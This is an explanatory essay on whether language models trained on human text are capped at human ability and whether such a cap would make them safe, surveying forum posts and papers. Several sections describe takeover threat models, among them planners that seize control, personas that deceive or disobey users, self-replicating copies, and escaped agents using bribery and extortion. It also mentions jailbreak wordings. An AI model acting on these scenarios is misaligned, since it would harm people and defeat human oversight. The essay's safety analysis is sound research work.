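# Does learning from human text cap AI at human ability, and would such a cap make it safe?

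## The argument that imitation limits ability, and the terms it uses

A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT or Claude, gets most of its knowledge by practising predicting the next piece of a text that somebody wrote. Some people find this comforting because they expect a program that learns by copying people to end up about as good as the people it copies. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go, by contrast, surpassed every human player. The term "imitation ceiling" refers here to this supposed limit on programs that learn by copying. Whether the limit exists affects how far current methods of building AI can go. It also matters for safety, because the gravest worries about AI mostly concern machines far more capable than the people trying to control them.

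Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether AI systems that imitate humans are limited to human performance or will surpass it. He said he had found little discussion of this question, despite the technical literature on imitation learning. There is much more discussion now, but much of it conflates claims that need separate evidence.

### How a language model learns

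A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually followed. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0.

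A simple example shows much of the intuition behind the imitation ceiling. Suppose the training text has many places where somebody wrote "17 × 24 =" and then an answer. Nine writers in ten put 408, the correct answer, and one in ten puts 398. (The figures are invented, and each answer counts here as one token.) A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 398 a probability of 0.1 gets an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.99 and 398 a probability of 0.01 gets a higher penalty, 0.47, because it underestimates how often the mistake appears in the text. The best predictor of these writers therefore matches their error rate, and a program that drew its answers at random from the predictor's probabilities would be right exactly as often as they are.

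A model trained to predict text can learn things that nobody set out to teach it. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes how Alec Radford of OpenAI trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had also become very good at telling angry reviews from happy ones. Knowing the reviewer's mood helps predict the next character. Developers now train models the same way on nearly all the text on the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which does little besides continue text until developers train it further.

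One kind of further training, supervised fine-tuning, continues the prediction training on examples that the developers picked. In another, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. The reward may come from people's preferences, which is how OpenAI turned a text predictor into ChatGPT. It may also come from a verifier, a program that checks answers, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker for mathematics or a scoring function for an engineering design. Training on a verifier's rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the multiplication example, the verifier multiplies the numbers itself. The model tries the problem many times, earning a reward for each 408 and none for each 398, and the probability of 408 climbs from 0.9 towards 1 regardless of what proportion of writers got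 it wrong.

Inference-time search means spending more computation on a single problem after training, by reasoning at greater length, sampling many answers, or running a guided search through partial ones. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of a search. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation requires a stronger teacher, so it spreads the best existing abilities more cheaply but does not directly advance them.

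Self-play, by contrast, can work without any human examples. The system plays a game against copies of itself, the rules determine who won, and the games become its training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go this way.

### The reassurance

Game-playing programs shaped people's fears about AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol years before most observers expected a program to do so, and many of them called its moves alien. People could easily imagine a later system beating humans in the wider world as these programs had beaten them at board games.

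JustisMills (2024), in *LLMs seem (relatively) safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took comfort from AI progress having come through language models rather than systems like AlphaZero. AlphaZero could generate unlimited training games by playing itself, so only computation limited it. Language models are "self limiting" because they need human writing, which is finite. JustisMills also argued that models trained on human text pick up a serviceable idea of human values, and that a mind whose basic activity is playing human roles seems less threatening than one whose basic activity is maximizing a score. The post claims only relative safety. JustisMills expected progress towards superintelligence to be a slog, but did not claim that it would fail, and was more worried about AI in 2024 than five years earlier.

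Others have put the case more strongly. Step by step, the strong version runs:

1. A language model learns by predicting what people produce.
2. Its ability therefore levels off near human level.
3. Later training only brings out what is already there.
4. So the system will not gain the decisive advantage that takeover scenarios assume, that is, a lead so large that nobody could stop it.

The first step fairly described most of the training that models received in early 2024. Even then, a reader objected under the post that the shortage of text affects only pretraining, since models can also learn from rewards. JustisMills replied that, as far as they knew, reward training was a thin layer applied at the end. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* has since reported that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major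 general-purpose model. No leading system is still trained purely by imitation, so the argument now depends far more on its third step.

The last step also depends on the assumption that ability near the human level is not enough for a takeover. One reader of the forum post *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* thought imitators were likely to be safe because imitation would probably not give them "godlike powers", and did not trust people, or copies of people, to use such powers kindly. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, expected language models to stall before they transformed the world, but still feared AI because he expected some other kind of system to go further.

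### What "beyond human" can mean

"Near human level" is a vague ceiling, and the argument depends partly on that vagueness. People mean at least four things when they call a system's performance superhuman.

The weakest sense of exceeding human ability is doing better than the average person. Leading systems now pass professional licensing examinations in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, which most people could not do without years of study. This is consistent with an imitation ceiling, because lawyers and doctors wrote the texts the systems learned from. A stronger sense is that the system beats the best living expert at a given task. The strongest is that it does better than the whole field could by pooling its people and tools. *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises the difference between the two weaker senses when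 it asks whether the difficulty of predicting internet text is limited by human intelligence in general or by that of the smartest person who wrote any of it. The answer matters because a system that matched the best specialist in every field would stay under the ceiling in each one, but would have a wider range of expertise than any living person.

The fourth sense applies to results, regardless of who or what produced them. A result lies outside the human record if, as far as documents show, nobody had proved, found or built it before. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has this sense in mind when he talks about superintelligence. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports, in Portuguese, his remark that superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself. But a result can be outside the record without being difficult to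 get. The product of two random sixty-digit numbers, for example, is almost certainly a number that nobody has ever written down. A new result counts as evidence against the ceiling only if there is some sign that capable people had wanted it and failed to get it.

A system may also exceed people in one of these senses on one task and do worse than a child on another. The *International AI Safety Report* calls such abilities "jagged" and notes that strong systems have made mistakes on simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a system has passed the ceiling without specifying the task and the sense.

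### Three claims that support the ceiling

People who believe in the imitation ceiling may believe any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the other two.

The prediction claim is that a model trained to predict human text cannot, or at least will not, exceed the people who wrote it. Evidence against it would be a model that was trained only by prediction, on the output of people or programs of known skill, and that outperforms every one of them. Prediction must be the only training because a commercial model that beats experts today may do so because of its reward training. And unless the sources' skill is known, nobody can tell whether the model surpassed them.

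A broader version of the claim concerns concepts. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model from scratch on text from which every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, has been removed. The trained model would then be given linear algebra textbooks and asked tricky questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because each idea in the subject rests on several others, and the model, whose weights no longer change, would have to make sense of them all again for every token it produces. A commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations and build on those, and that reward training could make it better at doing so. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Success would count against the view that a language model can only rearrange the ideas in its training text. Failure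 would leave open how far a model can get with the ideas already there, which include most of what people have written down.

The data claim is that progress must slow because human text is finite, whereas self-play generates its own data. This was JustisMills's main argument, illustrated with rough numbers. If developers had already used 5% of the public text worth having, they might with much effort assemble a dataset twenty times as large, but not one a thousand times as large. JustisMills suspected that text written by the models themselves would not fill the gap, because it would repeat their blind spots. The claim is about the pace of progress and sets no particular level at which ability stops. Progress would slow near human level only if the text happened to run short at about that point. The claim would be wrong if ability kept rising at the old rate after developers had used up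 the fresh human text, and if they could trace the gains to data that machines had generated and checked.

Some of the firmest believers in a shortage of this kind are trying to build AI that avoids it, which should unsettle anyone who finds the shortage reassuring. Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote in 2025 that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge to be had from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025) reported in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. They proposed building systems that learn from their own experience instead. Silver, who compares human data to a fossil fuel, has since left DeepMind to do this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to go a long way. But investors have also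 backed Silver's approach, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the value of his company at $5 billion.

The elicitation claim is that reinforcement learning mostly makes abilities from pretraining more reliable and adds few new ones. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, defends a careful version of it. His default view is that pretraining supplies the moves that a long piece of reasoning needs, such as pressing on, backing up or trying another approach, and reward training teaches the model when to use each. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reward training raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, reward training contributes about 10 and imitation 322. Byrnes stresses that the 10 bits matter enormously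 in practice, because they turn a curiosity into a product. He also warns that the studies behind his view used older, openly available models and may not describe the best current ones.

The claim can be tested with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a base model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, a thousand independent tries have a 63% chance of including a success. The answer is within the base model's coverage, meaning that the model gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. If reward training then makes the model succeed on the first try, it has elicited an ability the base model already had. Evidence against the claim would be capability creation, where the trained model reaches answers that the base model could not reach within a large, stated number of samples.

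The two sides can still read one result differently. Byrnes uses the example of a problem that needs the right step twenty times in a row. A base model that gets each step right 10% of the time has a one in 10²⁰ chance of solving it, so no practical amount of sampling would find a solution. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. By the definition just given, that is capability creation, but Byrnes would not call it a new path to a solution, since the base model already knew every step. For the reassurance, the label matters less than the outcome, because a model that can combine twenty familiar steps without error may reach a result that none of the people it learned from ever reached.

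## Conceptual arguments on whether predicting people is capped at human ability

### The case for a cap

Well before ChatGPT, AI researchers were arguing that imitation has a ceiling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind, compared several ways of getting AI systems to do what people want. One was to have the systems imitate people who already behave well. Leike and colleagues doubted that this could compete with other methods for long, partly because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as whoever it imitates. They allowed that an imitator might carry out human actions faster and more reliably than people do, by smoothing out their inconsistencies.

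Leike and colleagues base their argument on credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. Someone who teaches a task by demonstrating it must already know roughly which actions matter, so the pupil inherits the limits of the teacher's understanding, whereas someone who only judges outcomes doesn't need to know this. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37, which turned the game in the program's favour. No human would have recommended the move, so nobody could have taught it by demonstration, but anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won. They therefore preferred to train systems on people's judgements of results. They also suspected that an imitator might do worse than the person it copies, because the insight that solves a problem (an analogy with some other field, say) may leave little trace in what the person visibly does.

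The same paper describes a way for imitation to lead beyond human ability. Suppose a model learns from experts how to break a question into smaller ones. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it would break the problem into questions about the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long people store them. Developers could then run many copies of the model at once, search its reasoning for inconsistencies and resolve them, or train a new model to give the final answers directly. So the cap that Leike and colleagues had in mind applies to imitation on its own.

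In 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a more careful version of the argument for a cap. A common argument about AI holds that human ability is not a special point on any scale, so a system improving rapidly towards human level will probably go well past it. Cotton-Barratt accepted this for abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as how well it picks up a language or generalises a pattern, but not for abilities that a model takes from its text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. A model gets better at legal advice by writing more like lawyers, and once it writes as good lawyers do, closer imitation brings no further improvement. He therefore thought it a mistake to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-3 to GPT-4 far above the human range.

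Cotton-Barratt distinguished three levels of predictor:

- The true distribution of human writing covers everything people might write, in this world and in others slightly different from it or slightly in its future, each with its correct probability. 
- The best model learnable from existing text is a neural network of feasible size that has seen only what people have actually written, and has had a large but finite amount of computation (he suggested all the world's current computing power for a year). 
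- Actual models learn from less text and predict even that text less well. Cotton-Barratt compared them to a drunk version of the best learnable model.

He illustrated the gap with the problem of finding the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one. The true distribution probably gives the right answer most of the time. The best learnable model almost certainly gets it wrong if it must answer at once, because a network does only a limited amount of computation for each token and long division needs more. Writing out the steps would help, since each extra token allows another round of computation.

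Human ability is not one of these levels. Cotton-Barratt thought that a predictor with access to the true distribution might hold more knowledge about the world than humanity has, and could identify which proposed scientific theories were plausible continuations of current progress. He did not expect this to extend to radically new technology, since a text describing such a thing is more likely to be fiction. One reader objected that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had not meant to deny that larger models would do superhuman things. He expected the trend to break somewhere near human level, because the mechanism driving it would stop working there and other, probably somewhat slower, mechanisms would have to take over. These included further training on a measure of success and giving models time to reflect. He also thought that human-level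 systems could transform the world through speed alone. His forecast is about pace, so a model that beat every human expert at some task would not refute it.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against a cap at human ability in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023). He said that a program learning to imitate human text may need abilities that the humans lack, because it has to predict the text, and predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

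Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but the predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8633. Suppose the writer chose two different primes at random from the 25 below 100, and each number counts as one token. A predictor that cannot factor gives the right prime a probability of 1/25 and gets a penalty of 3.22. One that can factor narrows the choice to 89 or 97 and gets a penalty of 0.69. Training therefore pushes towards factoring, which the writer never had to do. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still choose and multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. He did not expect any GPT to manage that. His point was only that predicting text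 can be harder than writing it.

Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened that day, perhaps something no human was clever enough to foresee. The author only had to write it down. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with a compact version of the point: text is a shadow cast by the processes that caused it, and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. People also spend hours or days on a piece of writing, while the model must predict each token in a couple of hundred sequential steps of computation.

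Human mistakes also make prediction harder. In the multiplication example earlier, a predictor that had no information about the individual writers could do no better than match their error rate. To bring the penalty close to zero, it would have to work out the right answer and also infer each writer's weaknesses from the rest of the page, so that it could predict who was about to slip. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who correctly guesses which errors her character will make, without being as error-prone herself. His extreme case is a person inventing nonsense words. Anyone can do that, but a mind that could assign a 20% probability to the next word before it was invented would be far beyond any human's. He concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

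Some training text did not come from human minds. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's argument pointed out that the same kind of network, trained on the output of weather stations, would learn to forecast that output, and its accuracy would not depend on how well people can forecast it. The same applies to server logs, error reports from crashed programs, and DNA sequences. Another reader noted that training text already includes the output of statistical software, so merely predicting it gives superhuman performance in some areas.

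In most of these cases the source had something that the predictor lacks. The list-maker had the primes, the scientist had the finished experiment, and the weather station had a thermometer. Leike and colleagues were thinking of an imitator that faces the same task as its demonstrator with the same information. Their rule holds in that case, because matching the source perfectly means performing as well as the source. When the source has an advantage, matching its output without that advantage takes more ability than producing it did. The extra ability would also show when the model is used, since a model that could accurately continue a paper from its methods section would in effect be forecasting experiments. Yudkowsky's examples about mistakes are different because the predictor's extra knowledge goes into reproducing the mistake, and a user who simply reads the output sees only the wrong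 answer.

However, no predictor can recover information that the text does not contain. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) derives a bound on how accurately a model can infer what a speaker meant, given how much information the words contain about the meaning. One test used pronouns that speakers leave out, as some languages allow. The bound on accuracy was 0.94, and no model exceeded it. Language models trained on web-scale data did not do considerably better than the baseline of 0.85, which is itself unimpressive because about four-fifths of the pronouns in the data were explicit. Limits of this kind apply to Cotton-Barratt's best learnable model as well as to present ones. But they depend on the information in the words, so there is no reason to expect them to match the level of human ability. The text may contain too little information for a model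 to match a person who was there on some questions, but enough on others to support conclusions that nobody has drawn.

### From a hard task to an able model

An essay on the limit of language models takes Yudkowsky's argument much further. It argues that text prediction can scale to superintelligence, and calls the idea of a bound at the median writer, or even the most capable one, "completely laughable". Human writing records most of humanity's explicit knowledge, and much of it reports on the world, so a sufficiently good predictor would have to learn how the world works. On this view, all of humanity's recorded knowledge is a lower bound on what a model could learn, and a strong model would also reach conclusions that the record implies but nobody has yet drawn.

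The essay qualifies this argument with three caveats. People have never written down most of their tacit knowledge, the know-how they use but cannot state. The text may fit many possible worlds equally well, so even a perfect fit would leave some features of the real one undetermined. A model's design may also prevent it from reaching what its training data would permit. The last caveat matters most for the ceiling, because reasoning about what happens "in the limit" ignores the shortage of computation and data that every real system faces.

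The most careful criticism of Yudkowsky, posted in reply to his essay, concerns the same gap. The critic agreed that predicting internet text does not cap a system at human level, but thought the difficulty of the task proved very little about what a system would learn. Evolution and experience have shaped human brains partly to predict what their senses will report. In its unlimited form, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, since it includes everything in the observable universe that leaves a trace. Physicists who found the Higgs particle, for example, were in a sense predicting the readings of their instruments. Yet the difficulty of this task has not made people superhuman, and neither does trying to predict winning lottery numbers, which is impossible.

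The critic concluded that people and GPTs are both bounded predictors, with limited resources that are best used where they reduce error most. A bounded model would waste effort trying to predict random slips, which are almost unpredictable. Systematic mistakes have causes, and the most efficient way to predict them is often to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind them. A model that does this would think more like the people it predicts than Yudkowsky's actress does. The critic judged GPT-4 superhuman in breadth, because it models the writing of all humanity at once, but worse than people at forming abstractions from few examples.

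Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the argument that imitating human text cannot produce anything smarter than the text. He agreed that the tasks humans face are just as unlimited in principle. He and his critic therefore agree that the difficulty of the task sets no cap, and the critic is right that this leaves open how capable any particular model will be.

In another forum exchange, researchers argued about how a model that predicts people well might work inside. They distinguished two ways that imitation could be related to optimisation, meaning a search among options for one that serves a goal. In the first, the model plans because it is copying people who plan, so one would expect its planning to be roughly as good as theirs. In the second, the model uses a general ability to search for good answers to work out what a person would write, and that ability need not be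 limited to the human level.

The participant who drew the distinction thought that existing language models clearly belonged to the first kind, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by finding a text whose continuation depended on the solution. Another participant expected this to change as networks grow. They argued that a detailed model of a human brain is enormously complicated to learn, and that a system might predict people with a simpler description if it understood how evolution and circumstances made them the way they are. They expected any system that sophisticated to be an optimiser itself. Others disputed whether training favours simple methods over ones that run quickly. The first participant did not think argument alone could settle the matter, and added that a system could behave superhumanly while remaining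 the first kind, for instance by imitating people at high speed or by using an imitation of a person as one component of a planner.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do more than interpolate, which means handling a new case by blending cases they have seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task on which interpolation provably scores 0% but a transformer with only two layers reached up to 100%. Some critics hold that language models only interpolate, in which case the patterns in the training data would bound their ability. The result shows that the design doesn't impose this limit, but it doesn't show how often large models go beyond interpolation. The task also didn't involve human text, and according to the paper, transformers often do interpolate when interpolation works.

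*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) compares deployed language models with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the shorter ones. People who argue from "the limit" of text prediction often have something like this predictor in mind. The models fell short of it on sequences of digits, though part of the shortfall may come from the software that serves them. The result covers only those models on that class of sequences and does not show that a neural network could never do better, but it gives a reason not to assume that present systems have the powers of a perfect predictor.

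### People the model has never seen

A model that can only predict human behaviour is not necessarily limited to the humans in its training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how much useful work people could get from a model that only predicts. It compares the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a capable model has to represent both the writer and those surroundings, though it will represent things near the writer in more detail than things far away.

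A prompt then serves as evidence about what the camera saw. The model infers what sort of world would most probably contain a document that begins this way, and continues the document accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. The prompt can describe a situation that never occurred. For example, one could condition on a researcher starting a project and ask for what the researcher has written a year later. To answer well, the model has to work out what happened during that year. One could also ask for the work of researchers in 2050, or of a group that does not exist.

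This widens the source the imitator has to match, but the output is only as good as the work the model predicts is likely. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), the model wrote that there was no single solution. This was a sound prediction, since documents with such titles do not contain solutions. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote something that at least looked like an attempt, but it promised a solution in general terms without giving one.

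Prompts with future dates also worked poorly. A related model often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that such models mostly generate text from a different version of the present instead of predicting the future. They suggested training on text in order of date, or labelling each text with its date and web address, so that a model would treat a future date in a prompt as genuine. Without such a change, they noted, a model might be capable of superhuman work on a task but never produce it, because no one alive would plausibly have done that work.

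Hubinger and colleagues still accepted a limit, which they called "max human", on how far they thought people could safely push a predictor. They did not offer it as the most that a predictor could do. It covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, for which they suggested five years. They stopped there because, if a user asks for something that no conceivable group of people could do, the most likely author is an AI, and the model will predict what an AI would write. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 would have pointed to exceptional human players and by 2022 almost certainly pointed to a computer.

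A limit that high is of little use to anyone hoping for a ceiling near human competence, because five years of work by an excellent team would normally include results that are not in the human record when the model produces them. But a real model might not be able to predict that work accurately. Unless it can do the research or reach the same conclusions another way, it can only write something that sounds like a discovery. Leike and colleagues worry that the thinking behind an insight may leave little trace in what people do, and that worry applies fully here.

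### Which version of the prediction claim survives

A text predictor can exceed the people who wrote its text. When writers knew something that the predictor has to work out, predicting their text can take more ability than writing it did. A cap at human ability also doesn't apply to text that came from instruments and software. Predictors have exceeded their sources in at least some narrow cases, such as chess models that were trained only on the games of weaker players and went on to beat them.

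There is a stronger case that a predictor *will not* go far beyond people if prediction is its only training. Training on an essay, a legal opinion or a business plan rewards the predictor for giving high probability to what the author actually wrote, including the parts a better author would have changed. It does not directly reward improving the text. A model may still do better on such tasks than the people it learned from, because it makes fewer careless slips, combines what different people know, or continues a prompt that implies an unusually good author. Conceptual arguments cannot determine the size of these gains, which has to be measured.

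That leaves something close to Cotton-Barratt's position, in which improvement through closer imitation slows near the level of the best human work and further progress depends mostly on other methods. This is a reasonable expectation about pretraining, but it does not settle how far those other methods can go.

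## Conceptual arguments on whether human-level ability would be safe

Suppose the imitation ceiling is real, and no system that learned from human text ever does a task better than the best person at it. Such a system might be safe because it would be too weak to do enormous harm, or because it would behave as people do, and hardly anyone would choose to do harm on that scale. People usually make the first argument, but the best-known paper defending imitators relies mainly on the second.

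### Why a faithful imitator might be safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind wrote *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, the paper behind the forum post of the same name. It circulated in 2024, and AI Magazine published it in November 2025. Cohen and Hutter ask whether a very advanced program trained to imitate people would gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction.

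Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A program that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people very poorly in both respects and be easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it would probably do neither. Training pushes the program towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they regard as a fundamentally safe target. They say that anyone who predicts disaster from such training should have to justify every step leading to it.

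This argument doesn't depend on a ceiling on ability. It gets stronger as the imitator improves, whereas in most arguments about dangerous AI, more capable systems are more worrying.

The case for safety requires the imitator to stay faithful in situations that its training did not cover. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a result of this kind for an idealised imitator that asks the person it copies for help whenever its best models of that person disagree. If an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability with the imitator in charge. The theorem doesn't cover chatbots, because developers train them on a fixed collection of text and then release them with no author to consult about what comes next.

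### The planner inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, most of which involve some part of the program taking control of the rest to pursue its own goals. One starts from Yudkowsky's 2023 remark that if a program can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal), the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the objection, this internal planner would probably discover that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its goals, and would then do so.

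Their first answer is that the objection conflates human planning, which is fairly good but slightly lazy, with ideal planning, which would use every resource within reach. Predicting what people write requires simulating human planning, and nobody has shown that simulating ideal planning would improve the predictions.

Their second answer is that a planning routine only produces a plan. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of how those actions affect the world. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and operate a bank account. The routine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something executes them. An imitator would run the routine only to work out what some person would do next, and nothing in the objection explains why any part of the program would carry out the plan.

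This is a good reply to the fear that a planner will break out from inside the model. It is less helpful when developers connect the model's output to a real email account, as they do with AI agents, because the emails are then actually sent. Safety then depends on the first answer, that the plan will be the sort a person would make.

Some people worry that a model might come to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent machine taking over the world, and continue the story accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model would be imitating a human author, and that no human author can write a takeover plan that works outside the story. This reply assumes that imitation caps the model at human ability, so a reader who rejects that cap has less reason to accept the reply.

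### Whether people are safe to imitate

The paper's first premise drew the sharpest criticism. In a reply to *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so there is no historical evidence of what a person would do with that power. Barnett expected imitators to be safe because they would lack power, but he added that almost any AI proposal can be made safe by keeping the system weak, and that relying on weakness alone seemed unsound in the long run.

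Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper there, defended it. He thought that someone given $10 million would have little desire to take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would be similarly content. Barnett disagreed. He thought many people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% would. Grilo also argued that there would be many imitators, that none would become all-powerful overnight, and that new inventions usually spread through the economy. These are reasons to expect a balance of power, and they would apply to many other kinds of AI too.

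Barnett is right that the absence of past takeovers is weak evidence about motive. The second premise is stronger, since it is hard to imagine many people choosing extinction for themselves and their families, and Barnett himself was "pretty confident" that most would not. But this premise is only a reason to expect that an imitator would not cause extinction. It could still rule as a dictator and keep its subjects alive, as some people have done whenever they had the chance.

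Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people do want mass death, including certain religious extremists and radical environmentalists, and that a system might imitate them. Grilo replied that such groups could not afford to train a leading model, and that the leading models imitate people in general.

However, an extremist may not need to train their own model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a language model learns to continue text by every type of person in its training data. The prompt then tends to bring out one persona, which may not be kind. Developers try to train the model to adopt a kind one, but they cannot foresee every prompt, and users have found wordings that get around the training. A persona with an ordinary human wish for freedom or survival might deceive its users or disobey them. So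 although most people are decent, the model may sometimes imitate someone who is not.

### What the argument leaves out

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators. They contrast these with long-term planners, which developers train by reinforcement learning "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They think such planners pose a real extinction risk if they become competent enough, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of these systems. They worry that if governments put both kinds of system under one set of rules, objections to burdensome restrictions on the safer imitators would delay the rules for the dangerous planners.

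Today's leading models are not clearly on the safe side of that line. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents trained to stay close to a purely predictive model. Training penalises them for moving away from the predictor, and how much protection that penalty gives is a mathematical question. The argument from faithful imitation therefore applies directly to base models at most, and to a deployed product only to the extent that it still behaves like the base model.

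Even if the elicitation claim is right and reward training adds no new abilities, the training may still change what the model uses its existing abilities for. A verifier rewards a program that passes its tests, whether or not a decent programmer would have written it that way. A model could thus stay within the human range of skill but lose the human restraint that Cohen and Hutter rely on.

### Human skill in large quantities

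One problem with the argument from weakness is that a person's power depends on much more than skill. Bengio and colleagues consider the suggestion that imitation would at least keep an AI's capabilities at the human level. They reply that a model trained on nearly all written text can plan with a wider range of knowledge than any one person has. It can also use software tools, write new ones and run them on many machines. Some of those tools can search through possibilities faster than any person, as AlphaGo did.

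They also argue that millions of copies of one model could exchange information far faster than people can by speaking or writing. Because the copies could share the same goals, they could also avoid the differences that make it hard for people to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues add that a system with a goal would have a reason to copy itself, since more systems pursuing the goal make success more likely. They think self-replication alone may be enough for an AI trained by imitation to surpass human capabilities.

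None of these advantages requires any one copy to be better than the best human at any task. But the paper gives no estimate of how large they would be, and some of them have limits. People can use software tools too. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them checking each other's work may miss an error that a mixed group of people would catch. Self-replication also requires computers, and their owners might switch them off.

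Human-level systems would also have the advantage of speed, which is why Cotton-Barratt thought they could still transform the world. He pictured the language models of 2023 as a huge workforce of experts, unreliable but costing a small fraction of the minimum wage. He listed several dangers, including agents that escape control and gain influence through bribery and extortion, and a person or institution that uses automated labour to seize power. He didn't expect the first escaped agents to be able to cause a global catastrophe directly.

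A worked example gives an idea of the quantities. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each as skilled as a competent professional and ten times as fast. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760. The work done in a year, in person-years, is then

10,000 × 10 × (8,760 ÷ 2,000) = 438,000.

Faster copies would also produce each result sooner. Five years of one person's work is 10,000 hours, which a copy working ten times as fast would finish in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running around the clock. A team of copies could therefore reach the five-year "max human" limit of Hubinger and colleagues within two months, if the copies were as skilled as the people on whom that limit is based.

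The example assumes that the copies can do every part of the job without people correcting them, that the work divides perfectly, that nobody has to wait for anything, and that the company has enough chips. The number of copies is the least doubtful part of the example. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, compares the number of tokens that AI models process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. Its estimates range from about 7 million digital workers to tens of millions, but only for the narrow set of tasks that models could already do.

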